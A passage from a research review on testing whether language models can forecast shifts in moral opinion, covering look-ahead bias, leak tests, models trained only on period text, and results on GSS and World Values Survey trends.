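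Earlier experiments had shown where such instructions fail. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested three models on questions whose answers had changed, and counted a success when the model switched to the older answer. The success rate was about 82.5 percent for plain facts, such as who was president in a given year, and 70 percent for words that had gained a new meaning. It was only 19.2 percent when later knowledge affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 should give 2020 as the year of the next Tokyo Olympics, but the models tended to answer 2021, when the Games were held after the pandemic delayed them. Forecasts of moral opinion resemble the Olympics question, since a model's knowledge of later events can influence its answer even if the prompt doesn't mention them.

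Reasoning models did much better on these indirect questions, with success rates between 48 and 72 percent, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues. The two studies probably measured different things. A model can get the Olympics question right by working out that the pandemic moved the Games and then giving the original date. It has to know about the pandemic to do this, so a correct answer shows skill at imitating an earlier view rather than ignorance of later events.

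Better prompts help somewhat. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that adding a recall step to the prompt improved results most on the indirect questions. *TEMPO* (2026) proposes training a model to use only evidence from before a given date, rather than to forget later facts. Setting aside later knowledge should be easier for a dated event, such as an election, than for a general sense of which way moral opinion went.

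### Tests for a leak

One way to test whether a model remembers an outcome is to ask for it directly. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down that day, with "unknown" as a third option. They call the total probability the model assigned to "up" and "down" its lookahead propensity. For Kodak on July 29, 2020, when the shares rose by as much as 318 percent after news of a government loan, the model assigned a probability of 0.9999 to "up". The prompt contained no news, so this confidence could only have come from training.

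Lookahead propensity averaged about 0.88 for the stock-news sample in 2020 and almost zero in 2024, after the model's knowledge cutoff. To see whether memory also improved the forecasts that the model made from news headlines, Gao and colleagues estimated

outcome = β₁ × forecast + β₂ × propensity + β₃ × (forecast × propensity) + error

A positive β₃ means that forecasts predict better where the model has memorized more. The coefficient was positive before the knowledge cutoff, where a one-standard-deviation rise in propensity strengthened the forecast's effect by about a third. After the cutoff, it was no longer significant.

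A tester could do the same with GSS questions by naming a question and two years and asking the model whether the share giving a certain answer rose or fell. However, the model could answer "rose" on most questions without remembering the particular results, because its training text describes a general liberal trend. Knowledge of that trend is also a leak in a test with a 1975 cutoff.

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) look for leaks by changing the date in the prompt. In their example, the prompt forbids any knowledge from after May 2002, sets the current date to May 2005, supplies the latest figures for interest rates, growth and inflation, and asks for a forecast of the interest rate a year later. A second prompt is identical except that it sets the current date far beyond the model's release date. A model that followed the instruction should give the same range of forecasts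 both times, but none of the models they tested did. They warn that passing the test would not prove that a model is free of bias.

With moral opinion, even a failure would be hard to interpret. Suppose a tester presents the GSS figures up to 2000 as if they ran up to 2040. A society that reached 29 percent acceptance only in 2040 might have a different future from one that reached it in 2000, so a forecaster using no later knowledge could give different answers for the two versions.

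The other main test checks whether accuracy drops suddenly at the model's own knowledge cutoff. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's Brier score, where higher is worse, rose by about 0.13 at its cutoff, and DeepSeek's rose by about 0.17 at its cutoff four months later. If harder questions had caused the rises, both models should have got worse at the same time.

Comparing scores before and after the knowledge cutoff is not enough to measure leakage, though. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their knowledge cutoffs, so no outcome could have leaked. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, because a model's knowledge gradually goes out of date. Zhang and Stadie also proved that forecasts and outcomes alone can't show how much of a model's advantage comes from leakage. A tester needs other evidence,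 such as a sudden change in accuracy exactly at the knowledge cutoff, or a second model with no access to the outcomes, which can be used to measure how much accuracy falls with time alone.

They tested these methods by deliberately leaking outcomes to a model. They trained two copies of the model on the same news-style documents, except that only one copy's documents contained the outcomes. That copy's advantage jumped by 0.052 at the date where the planted documents stopped, compared with 0.012 for the other. Each question's outcome was stated in up to 64 planted documents. Among the questions with 64, leakage improved the Brier score by 0.010 on the easiest fifth and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth. Leakage therefore helps most on questions whose outcomes would have surprised a forecaster without later knowledge. In moral opinion, those outcomes are the large shifts, which are the most important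 to predict correctly in a backtest.

On recent commercial models, they found one clear jump, of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its knowledge cutoff of December 2025. Comparisons for several other models showed no significant jump, but many could have missed a leak smaller than about 0.05 to 0.1. A jump at the cutoff also reflects only events that had just happened, which people had written relatively little about. People have written about the moral changes of the 1990s for decades, so a model that shows no jump in 2025 could still have a large advantage in a test from 1990. There are also very few GSS rounds after a recent model's knowledge cutoff to use for comparison.

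All of these tests depend on knowing when a model's knowledge ends, and the developer's stated date may be wrong. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that a version of GPT-4o with a stated knowledge cutoff of October 2023 described a meeting between presidents Biden and Xi on November 15, 2023, when the prompt said its cutoff was later. (The model could have been guessing, since newspapers were discussing a possible meeting by October.) *OracleProto* (2026) cites evidence that the effective cutoff also varies by topic. The model's release date is a safer limit if the developer doesn't update the model later and the tester gives it no search tool. Search engines can also reveal later information when restricted to older pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages dated before 2020 and got results about American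 politics, although the date became politically important only in 2021.

### Training models that stop at a date

Developers can keep later knowledge out of a model by training it from scratch only on text from before the test's cutoff. For *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve such models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Training each one took about 2,000 hours of processor time on specialised chips. To check that the cutoffs held, they measured how well the models predicted the wording of business headlines from different quarters. Predictions got steadily worse after each model's cutoff, as expected if the training data contained no later text.

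They also used the series to measure look-ahead bias. For each year's headlines, they compared stock forecasts from the model whose training text ended the year before with forecasts from the 2024 model. The part of the 2024 model's signal that the earlier models lacked predicted an extra 0.26 percentage points of next-day return per standard deviation. Since the models had the same design and about the same amount of training text, most of that advantage probably came from later knowledge.

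He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, built a similar series with knowledge cutoffs from 1999 to 2024. They had the models complete lists of American presidents and sentences about major events. The models correctly gave 67 of 83 presidents and 76 of 80 events from before their cutoffs, and none from after. A model with a 1999 cutoff would suit the example from 2000 well because it leaves two decades of GSS results to predict. The *DATEDGPT* series starts too late for that.

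Models trained only on text from before a cutoff date lose a lot of ability. An automatic judge preferred the 1999 model's answers to those of Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, itself a small model, only 12.6 percent of the time. The 2024 model reached only 16.8 percent, so most of the weakness came from the small amount of training text (about a thirty-first of Qwen's), not the early date. The *DATEDGPT* models do about as well as other small models on average, but they score around 24 percent on MMLU, a four-option test of academic knowledge, which is about the same as guessing. Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, have since trained a series about three times as large, and stock portfolios based on it performed close to those based on models with no date limit.

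Researchers disagree about how much look-ahead bias matters in finance. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper by He's group, found that the bias was modest for stock returns and depended on the model and the task. The group's later study compared trading strategies by return relative to risk. The dated models scored 0.95 and a larger ordinary model scored 1.76, so the group concluded that at least 54 percent of the apparent predictability survives without leakage. The rest could come from leakage or from the larger model's greater ability. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) had a similar difficulty with economic forecasts. It found that modern models had memorized outcomes that were absent from the dated models' training data, but it could not determine whether large models memorize more than a small one.

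These estimates don't carry over directly to moral opinion, where look-ahead bias is probably worse. People write far more about major changes in opinion, such as the rise in support for same-sex marriage in the United States, than about an ordinary company's share price on a given day.

A model trained only on text from before a cutoff date can still take in some later knowledge, because documents in historical collections sometimes carry the wrong date. Later knowledge can also enter through the example conversations that teach a model to answer questions, which developers often prepare with modern models. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-4.1 screened out anything that depended on knowledge from after 1999, though they acknowledge that it could make mistakes. Yan and colleagues had a modern model write their examples using only words from the source document and simple connecting words.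 However, another modern model chose which documents were good enough to use, so present-day tastes could still have influenced the selection.

### Why leaks are harder to see in moral questions

A leaked share price is a fact about a particular day, but in a moral backtest the prompt and the model's general outlook can both bias the prediction toward the later view, even without recall of a survey result.

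The wording of the question can give away the answer. A tester who asks a model to forecast support for "marriage equality" from 1988 is using a phrase from the campaign that later won. The tester should use the survey's original words, which referred to "homosexual couples", along with a description of the debate written at the time.

The choice of issue can also reveal later knowledge. Paleka and colleagues compare the forecaster to someone who is asked by a time traveller from 2035 whether people will find alien life before 2040. The answer has to be yes, because a traveller from 2035 could not yet know that it was no. Similarly, a model asked to predict opinion on same-sex marriage from a 1985 cutoff, before the GSS had asked about it, can infer that the issue became important. Using every moral question in the survey at the cutoff removes this clue.

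Of the clues to later opinion, the model's trained-in values are the hardest to remove. Developers train models to give answers that people today find acceptable. If a model's forecasts lean toward those answers, it will seem to forecast well on every issue where the public later moved the same way. Leak tests that look for a drop in accuracy after the model's knowledge cutoff may miss this, because its forecasts would lean the same way on later questions.

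Indirect evidence suggests that modern models have trouble keeping the present out of their answers. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, had experts judge whether models' answers were plausible for a writer in 1914. The experts found GPT-4o's answers plausible 64 percent of the time. Extra training on period passages raised the smaller GPT-4o-mini from 48 to 80 percent. But when other experts had to pick the genuine period text from four passages, they chose it 56 percent of the time and the retrained model's answer only 30 percent. The judges also found it hard to decide how ethnocentric a writer in 1914 should sound. *Chronologic* (2026) offers a benchmark for this kind of task because users have had no easy way to tell an accurate answer from a caricature.

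Issues on which opinion reversed can help show whether present-day values bias a model's predictions. Acceptance of same-sex relations fell after 2021, so a model that leans toward acceptance should overestimate it in 2024. Ghenis's test includes that fall, but the models' training text covered some of the test's holdout period, which ran from 2010 to 2024.

A tester can also hide the question and give the model only a list of numbers. If the model's forecasts beat the trend line only when it sees the question, the advantage comes from knowing the subject. That advantage could reflect either insight into moral change or memory of what happened later.

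### Ranking the designs

The table ranks the available designs by how well they prevent look-ahead bias, from weakest to strongest.

| Design | What can still leak | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Modern model, no instruction | Everything in its training text | Score may be mostly recall |
| Modern model told to ignore later knowledge | Much of the same; 52% of the gap remained in Li and colleagues' test | Clean reasoning gives false reassurance |
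| The same, with leak tests and hidden subjects | General trends and trained-in values | Passing proves little |
| Modern model, with its score adjusted using a model that lacks the outcomes | Whatever the comparison fails to match | Suitable comparison models are rare |
| Dated model | Misdated text and modern training examples | Low ability |
| Modern model, survey rounds after its release | Hints from the tester's choice of questions | Covers only a few years |
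| Live forecast, published before the survey | Nothing about the outcome | Long wait for a score |

A live forecast is the best protection against later knowledge, but neither it nor a test on the survey rounds after a modern model's release can show today whether the model predicts change over 20 years.

A dated model seems the best choice for changes over decades, preferably alongside a model of the same size and design whose training text runs to the present. If both forecast answers to the same GSS questions from a 1999 cutoff, the difference in their errors gives a rough estimate of how much later knowledge helps. A poor result from the dated model would mean little, since it may be too weak for the task. But if it beat the trend line on a full list of questions, look-ahead bias would be an unlikely explanation.

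## Results of tests on modern language models and survey trends

The main tests of language models on opinion trends have used ordinary models trained on web text, despite the risk of look-ahead bias. In the most direct test, reported in a preprint by Ghenis, models receive the past results of GSS questions and predict later ones.

Ghenis listed 17 questions, on subjects such as sex, abortion, government spending and trust in other people, and tracked the share of respondents giving the liberal answer. The two main models were OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, with a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, and GPT-4o, with a cutoff of October 2023. Ghenis gave the model past results by year, told it that it was a social scientist at the time of the test's cutoff, and asked for a single percentage. The baselines were the last observed value, a fitted straight line, an ARIMA model, and exponential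 smoothing, a trend method that gives recent results more weight.

### Predicting 2024 from 2010

In the longest test, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct predicted the 2024 results from a 2010 cutoff. Its mean absolute error over 16 questions was 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for a prediction of no change. The table shows the predicted and actual change on each question.

| Liberal answer | 2010 | Predicted change | Actual change |
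|---|---|---|---|
| Too little spending on health | 60% | +20 | +14 |
| Legalize marijuana | 48% | +12 | +20 |
| Too little spending on race issues | 34% | +3 | +17 |
| Premarital sex not wrong at all | 53% | +3 | +12 |
| Government should reduce inequality | 42% | +3 | +12 |
| Too little spending on the environment | 57% | +3 | +9 |
| Too little spending on education | 72% | +3 | +4 |
| Allow abortion for any reason | 44% | +2 | +16 |
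| Government should help the poor | 28% | +2 | +11 |
| Most people try to be fair | 38% | +2 | +8 |
| Women are suited to politics | 79% | +2 | +3 |
| Approve of ban on school prayer | 44% | +2 | +2 |
| Describe themselves as liberal | 29% | +2 | 0 |
| Require gun permits | 74% | −2 | −4 |
| Most people can be trusted | 33% | −2 | −8 |
| Oppose the death penalty | 32% | −2 | +8 |

The model predicted a shift of 2 or 3 points on 14 of the 16 questions. It predicted larger shifts on the other two, health spending and marijuana, which account for almost half of its advantage over the no-change rule.

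Ghenis reports that the model got the direction right on 15 of the 16 questions, but marks only 14 as correct in the results table. Predicting a liberal shift on every question would have got 13 right. The model did better than this baseline on gun permits and trust, where it correctly predicted a decline, but worse on the death penalty. With 16 questions, a lead of one could easily be luck.

The model's average error is not hard to match either. Adding 8 points to every 2010 figure gives an error of 6.1, slightly better than the model's. Nobody in 2010 could have known that 8 was a good choice, but any whole number from 7 to 11 beats the model. Rosenfeld's average of 0.34 points a year, applied in the liberal direction for 14 years, gives a smaller shift and does worse than the model, with an error of about 6.9. So the model did roughly as well as someone who expected general liberalization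 and made a decent guess at its size.

The model's training text may also have covered most of the period it was predicting, which would have given it an unfair advantage. However, it doesn't seem to have recalled the survey figures. Ghenis gives 2018 results for five of the 16 questions, and repeating them would have missed the 2024 figures by 4.6 points on average, while the model missed by 9.8. On race issues, for instance, it predicted 37 percent, although the share was already 56 percent in 2018. Less specific information in the training text could still have helped with its two bold forecasts, since marijuana laws and health care were both major news in the 2010s.

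The question on same-sex relations is missing from these results, although it is on the list of 17. The share giving the liberal answer rose by about 13 points between 2010 and 2024, so including the question would have raised the error of the no-change rule. Its effect on the model's error is unknown because Ghenis doesn't report the model's prediction for it.

### The forecast that missed the reversal

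A cleaner test centers on that question. GPT-4o's training data could not have included the 2024 results, because interviewing began in April 2024, six months after the model's knowledge cutoff. Ghenis gave the model six past figures on same-sex relations, from 11 percent in 1973 to 62 percent in 2021. It predicted 69 percent for 2024, but the actual figure was 54.7 percent. On marijuana, it predicted 73 percent, and the actual figure was 68.5 percent.

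Most of the fall on same-sex relations was probably real, and a forecaster in 2021 had little reason to expect it. But simple rules applied to the same six figures would all have produced closer forecasts.

| Forecast for 2024 | Prediction | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Line fitted to all six figures | 60.6% | 5.9 |
| Last value | 62% | 7.3 |
| Random walk with drift from 1973 | 65.2% | 10.5 |
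| Line through 2010 and 2021 | 67.5% | 12.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 14.3 |

The share had risen by 5 points between 2018 and 2021, and GPT-4o predicted a faster rise of 7 points over the next three years. Signs of a change had appeared before the model's knowledge cutoff. The GSS released its 2022 figure of 61 percent in May 2023, and Gallup's measure fell from 71 to 64 percent that same month. The prompt set the date as 2021, so the model may have ignored this evidence as instructed, or it may never have learned it.

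Ghenis shows that acceptance fell among Democrats, independents and Republicans, and in every age group, so a forecaster could not have found the reversal by looking for one unusual group. Among people aged 18 to 29, acceptance dropped from 79 to 69 percent. Other opinions did not show the same decline, and support for allowing abortion for any reason rose from 56 to 60 percent.

GPT-4o did better over all 17 questions. *Simulating Values*, the book chapter on the same project, gives the model's average error from 2021 to 2024 as 4.8 points, compared with 7.2 for a straight line and 10.6 for the historical mean. Ghenis describes language models as 2.2 times as accurate as trend methods, but that ratio holds only against the historical mean, the weaker baseline. Against the straight line, it is 1.5.

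The chapter's comparison also leaves out the no-change rule, which is often the hardest baseline to beat over so short a period. For the six questions with published figures for both years, predicting no change from 2021 gives an average error of only 3.3 points. Six questions are too few to show how the rule would do on all 17, but this low error makes the missing comparison important.

### Overconfident ranges and forecasts to 2100

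Ghenis also asked GPT-4o for 90 percent ranges. It gave 66 to 72 percent for same-sex relations and 70 to 76 percent for marijuana, and both actual results fell outside these ranges. Across the tests, 90 percent ranges from the language models and the baselines contained the actual result only about 40 to 50 percent of the time.

A second method did better. The model gave five percentiles of its forecast for each question, from the 10th to the 90th. The middle 50 percent range contained the result 47 percent of the time, but the 80 percent range did so only 59 percent of the time. Ghenis then used a technique from weather forecasting to find the best correction, which was to widen the ranges by 21 percent. The correction was fitted to the 2024 results, so good coverage of those results is not evidence that it will work on new ones.

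With this correction, GPT-4o produced forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100, which the table shows with their 80 percent ranges. Ghenis describes them as predictions registered for future checking, not as reliable projections.

| Liberal answer | 2024 actual | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex relations not wrong at all | 55% | 66% (57–75) | 75% (64–86) | 80% (69–91) |
| Legalize marijuana | 68% | 72% (57–87) | 80% (57–103) | 80% (57–103) |
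| Premarital sex not wrong at all | 65% | 70% (59–81) | 80% (69–91) | 80% (69–91) |
| Allow abortion for any reason | 60% | 60% (51–69) | 60% (42–78) | 60% (37–83) |
| Oppose the death penalty | 40% | 42% (33–51) | 45% (34–56) | 55% (32–78) |
| Most people can be trusted | 25% | 28% (21–35) | 27% (18–36) | 27% (18–36) |
| Describe themselves as liberal | 29% | 30% (25–35) | 30% (23–37) | 31% (24–38) |

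The range for marijuana extends to 103 percent, which is impossible. On five of the seven questions, the range for 2100 is no wider than the one for 2050, although uncertainty should grow over another half-century. Acceptance of same-sex relations in 2024 was already below the lower limit for 2030, which Ghenis takes as a sign that the model underestimates the risk of reversal.

It is also unclear which forecast has been registered, because *Simulating Values* gives a different one for acceptance of same-sex relations in 2030, with a central figure of 62 percent and a range of 49 to 75. A result of 53 percent would count as a success for one version and a failure for the other. The chapter also puts acceptance in 2022 at 72 percent, which implies a 17-point fall by 2024, but the GSS figure for 2022 was 61 percent.

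Ghenis acknowledges many of the study's weaknesses. It was exploratory, with no analysis plan registered in advance, and its framing changed during the work. All the chosen questions had shown some historical change, which may make the models look more accurate than they are. The older model may have seen GSS trends in training, and the cleanest test covers three years at most, so claims about decades are speculative. The GSS changed its survey mode after 2018, and it covers only the United States. Even accurate forecasts would not settle how to combine different people's values into a goal for an AI system. Ghenis leans toward treating the reversal as short-term noise.

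### Filling gaps in old surveys

An earlier study, *AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023), appears to show much better results over longer periods. Kim and Lee trained a model on the answers of 68,846 GSS respondents to 3,699 questions between 1972 and 2021, with every answer reduced to one of two sides. A language model, Alpaca-7B, turned the text of each question into numbers. The rest of the system learned numbers for each respondent and each survey year, then combined the numbers for question, respondent and year to estimate the probability that a given person would agree.

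One study tested a language model on what it called retrodiction, estimating the answers to a question in a year when the survey did not ask it. The researchers hid all the answers to some questions in some years and had the model reconstruct them. The probability that the model ranked a random person who agreed above a random person who disagreed was 0.862, where guessing would give 0.5. Its estimate of the national share who agreed was within 5 points of the actual figure 74 percent of the time.

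The model did much worse on questions it had never seen in any year. Its score fell to 0.701, and its estimate of the national share was within 5 points only 17.5 percent of the time and within 10 points about a third of the time.

Kim and Lee call part of the retrodiction test "forecasting" because the hidden year came after every year for which the model was given answers to that question. The average error there was 4.9 points, and accuracy declined little even when the gap was eight years or more. However, the model was filling a gap in a survey year for which it had other answers, whereas a backtest of forecasting would withhold all data from that year. For example, when the model estimates support for same-sex marriage in 2018 without any answers to that question after 2010, it still has the same people's 2018 answers on many other subjects, including whether same-sex relations are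 wrong.

Removing whole groups of questions that the survey asked together tested whether closely related questions were giving the answer away. After their removal, 73 percent of the estimates were still within 5 points. This shows that the model doesn't depend on one near-duplicate question, but its training data still included the respondents' other answers from the same year. Scrambling the information about survey years barely reduced accuracy (from 0.857 to 0.849), while scrambling the information about respondents reduced it to 0.720. The model therefore relied mainly on information about respondents and questions, and very little on information about time.

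Simple rules also did well where they could be used. A trend curve fitted separately to each question had an average error of 3.0 points, compared with 3.8 for the language-based model. This comparison favours the curves, because they need at least two past results and so can't be used on the hardest cases. When the nearest known result was three or more years away, the model did slightly better, with an error of 4.7 points against 5.4. The model is most useful for questions that appeared in the survey only once, because a trend curve can't be fitted to them.

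Kim and Lee's model could help build an outcome series. They compared its estimates with other organisations' polls from years when the General Social Survey (GSS) had not asked the question, and found an average difference of 12 points. Actual GSS results differed from such polls by 11 points even when both asked matching questions in the same year, so the model was nearly as close to the polls as the real survey was. But a tester would need to be careful, because differences of that size are larger than most of the changes a backtest tries to predict.

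### Predicting the partisan split over COVID-19

*In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) used GPT-3, a web-trained OpenAI model, to predict how American liberals and conservatives would divide over the COVID-19 pandemic. The model's training text ended in October 2019, before the pandemic began. OpenAI had not yet trained this version to answer like a polite assistant, so values introduced by that training were less of a concern.

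Each prompt began in the voice of either a committed liberal Democrat who had voted for Hillary Clinton or a committed conservative Republican who had voted for Donald Trump. It then mentioned a pandemic caused by a new coronavirus and named one of 49 disputed issues, such as mask mandates. The model had to finish a sentence giving the speaker's opinion. The researchers varied the wording and collected 500 completions for each prompt, for a total of 179,000. A program scored whether each completion was closer in meaning to, for example, "good idea" or "bad idea". A prediction counted as correct if the liberal and conservative completions differed in the same direction as the two groups did in later surveys.

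The method found the known partisan divide on 35 of 37 established political issues. On COVID-19, it got the direction of the divide right in 84 percent of cases. The simulated liberals were more willing to be vaccinated and more supportive of mask mandates and business closures. The model wrongly showed conservatives as more afraid of the virus and more in favour of requiring proof of vaccination on planes and in bars. When Kozlowski and colleagues had the model explain these answers, the simulated conservatives often described the virus as a foreign weapon, while simulated liberals who were not afraid tended to trust scientists and the government to deal with it.

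Random guessing would get 50 percent right, but a better baseline is the rule that liberals favour the more cautious option. This rule is right about proof of vaccination and fear of the virus, which the model got wrong, but it is wrong about travel bans, which Democrats were less likely to support. It might well have matched the model's overall score.

However, the rule was far less obvious in 2019. Kozlowski and colleagues point out that psychologists had linked conservatism to fear of threats and contamination, and that Republicans had worried more than Democrats about Ebola in 2014. The model inferred the correct rule from older political writing. But the predictions on many of the 49 issues follow from that one rule, so they provide far less evidence than 49 independent forecasts would.

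The model had no knowledge of the pandemic, but the researchers chose the issues after people had begun arguing about them, and the prompt told the model that each was controversial. The test also covered only which group would be more favourable, not how many people would hold a view or how opinion would change over time. The result is good evidence that a model can work out how existing political camps will react to a new issue, but a backtest of moral change also needs to check whether it can predict when those camps will change their views.

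### Newer models and changes of direction

GPT-4o is now an old model, and its failure in 2024 was on one question in one country. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tested four newer models on 40 countries. The models were GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The researchers gave each model a country and a year between about 1999 and 2023 and asked how people there would have answered ten World Values Survey questions that year. They then placed the models' answers and the real ones on Inglehart and Welzel's two-dimensional cultural map.

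The models' training text could have included the survey results, so this was not a forecast and, if anything, should have been an easier task. The models were fairly good at placing countries near their latest surveyed position, with average errors of 0.15 to 0.24 on a map where a typical country lies 0.40 from the centre. They were much worse at reproducing the changes over time that led to those positions.

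Among the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically reproduced only 45 to 68 percent of the distance. They also exaggerated movement in the four countries that had barely changed. The models got the direction of change roughly right for 83 to 92 percent of countries. However, nearly all had moved toward more secular and self-expressive values, so a model could score well by showing every country moving that way.

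To test whether models capture when a country changed, Daryani and colleagues shuffled each model's steps between survey rounds. If a model captures the timing, its steps should match the real ones better in the correct order than in a shuffled one. Gemini passed this test in every version, and Claude passed in most. GPT-5.5 passed only when the test was limited to the 14 countries with four survey rounds, and Qwen never passed.

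Six countries had clearly reversed direction: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. A model succeeded on a country if its prediction turned sharply in the right survey round and covered at least half the real distance around the turn. Across four models and six countries, the models succeeded in four of 24 cases. Claude's prediction for Zimbabwe reversed almost fully at the right time but covered only 19 percent of the real distance. Six reversals are a small sample, and two of those countries had only three survey rounds, so a turn could appear at only one point.

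Together with GPT-4o's miss, these results suggest that language models mostly continue or smooth out trends and have trouble with reversals. The newer models could have been trained on accounts of these reversals and still usually failed to reproduce them, just as the older OpenAI model failed to repeat the 2018 GSS figures. Look-ahead bias may therefore help a model estimate where opinion ended up without helping it much with the path opinion took. If so, the bias would help most with lasting shifts.

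Other researchers also treat change over time as a weakness of current models. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) lists simulating how people change over the years as an unsolved task, partly because language models handle sequences of data poorly. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) proposes giving a model each group's past survey answers and information about events so that it can predict whether the group's values will shift or stay stable. Events may well help explain a reversal afterward, but to forecast one from an earlier cutoff, the model would have to use only the events known at that date or predict the later ones too.

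## Testing models trained only on period text

Period-trained models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date, largely avoid look-ahead bias. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans suggested backtesting as one use for such models, such as having a model trained on data up to 2019 forecast events up to 2024. The training text for several newer models ends in 1913 or 1930, before most of the changes in moral opinion that surveys have recorded.

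### How developers build them

The largest of these models is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*). It has 13 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns during training. Its training text comes from English-language books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The text ends in 1930 because American copyright has expired on works up to that year.

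In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM almost entirely on books from Harvard's library, plus some British books, parliamentary debates and court records. Economic historians led from the University of Zurich built Ranke-4B, a family of models with different cutoffs. In a blog article introducing the family (Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, in *History LLMs*), they report that models of this kind reproduce a period's beliefs more reliably than modern models do, but they give no figures.

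| Model | Parameters | Training text | Knowledge cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | End of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several, from 1913 to 1946 |

The supply of old text is limited, and much of it is in bad condition. Developers rely on optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns images of pages into text, but it often garbles old print. Levine and colleagues trained models on different versions of the same pre-1931 texts. With the same amount of computing, models trained on conventional OCR text performed only 30 percent as well as models trained on hand-transcribed text. Simple automatic cleaning of the OCR text raised this to about 70 percent. Newer AI-based OCR makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, which a model trained only on period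 text should not see.

To measure how training on old text affects performance, Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on web text. On average, talkie did worse than the twin on standard tests, but about half of the gap disappeared when they removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two models did similarly well at basic language and arithmetic. Luo and colleagues asked several period-trained models about events from before their cutoffs. The chat version of talkie gave the right year and some correct detail for 34.5 percent of the events, compared with 6.2 percent for the best version of TypewriterLM.

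Levine and colleagues hoped to release a successor to talkie in the summer of 2026. It was meant to be about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, but they do not seem to have released it by early December. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) still described talkie as one of the largest models of its kind.

### Later facts and modern values in the training

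Levine and colleagues used a program to find and remove documents containing phrases that looked too modern for 1930, but it missed some. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters correctly identified Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and could name New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can also give some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. A tester who asks it about the future of Prohibition therefore can't assume that its training data never mentioned the repeal of 1933.

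Luo and colleagues traced one kind of leak to library catalogues, which often date a journal by its first issue. The Journal of the House of Representatives began in 1789, so recent volumes passed the filter for text before 1913. An early version of TypewriterLM could generate the statement that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had abolished segregation, a leak that would invalidate a backtest on American racial attitudes.

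Such leaks seem rare. In the test of historical events, at most 0.9 percent of answers about events after a model's cutoff showed real knowledge of them. But TypewriterLM also failed to recall most events from before its cutoff, so a low rate does not prove that its training text contained no later material. Luo and colleagues warn that later social values may have leaked too, and that these are harder to detect than later facts.

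Tests on a finished model can miss later text that leaked into its training data. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a classical Chinese model whose training text was supposed to stop at 1840. The source collections had no publication dates, and the first method of dating the texts mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. Liu rebuilt the collection, then searched it for signs of later text that the cleaning rules had not used. The search still found modern editors' notes and at least four whole books that seemed to date from after 1840. None of Liu's tests on the model had revealed this material.

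Modern values can also enter when developers teach a model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues first used questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge talkie's answers and trained talkie toward the ones it preferred. The average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. After this stage, the 7-billion-parameter version also tended to answer in lists, as modern chatbots do. If a judge's preferences can make a model use more lists, they could also make its answers more tolerant, even if nobody asked the judge to assess morality. Levine and colleagues accept that this feedback makes the model less true to its period, and they hope to use period-trained models as judges in future.

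For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues limited the example answers to words from the source documents, much as Yan and colleagues had done. But modern models still helped choose the examples and wrote some of the questions. The base model is therefore the safest version for a moral backtest, because it has had no conversation training. It only continues text, so a tester can give it the opening of an essay and see what it writes next.

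### How well they represent their period

One way to check a cutoff is to measure how much later events surprise the model:

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) ÷ length of the text in bytes

Levine and colleagues measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the New York Times were to Talkie. Average surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. They see this as a first step toward measuring how far ahead a model can anticipate events. The measure is rough because an unfamiliar name or word can make a description surprising even if somebody in 1930 could have foreseen the event.

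Surprise also depends on which sources the developers had. Liu found that surprise began to rise in the 1820s, well before the intended cutoff of 1840, because the court chronicles in the training text stopped in 1820. Most of TypewriterLM's training text comes from the nineteenth century, so its answers may reflect the opinions of 1870 more than those of 1913. If so, a tester who used them as a baseline for 1913 would overestimate later change.

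*Chronologic*, a benchmark of historical representation released in September 2026, tests the models more directly. Its 866 questions come from 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. Many questions specify a writer's social position as well as a date, because people living at the same time disagreed with one another.

The benchmark has two scoring methods. The likelihood method checks whether a model gives a genuine period answer a higher probability than several wrong or anachronistic ones. In the other method, the model writes an answer and a modern AI model compares it with the period text. The two methods produce very different results for talkie.

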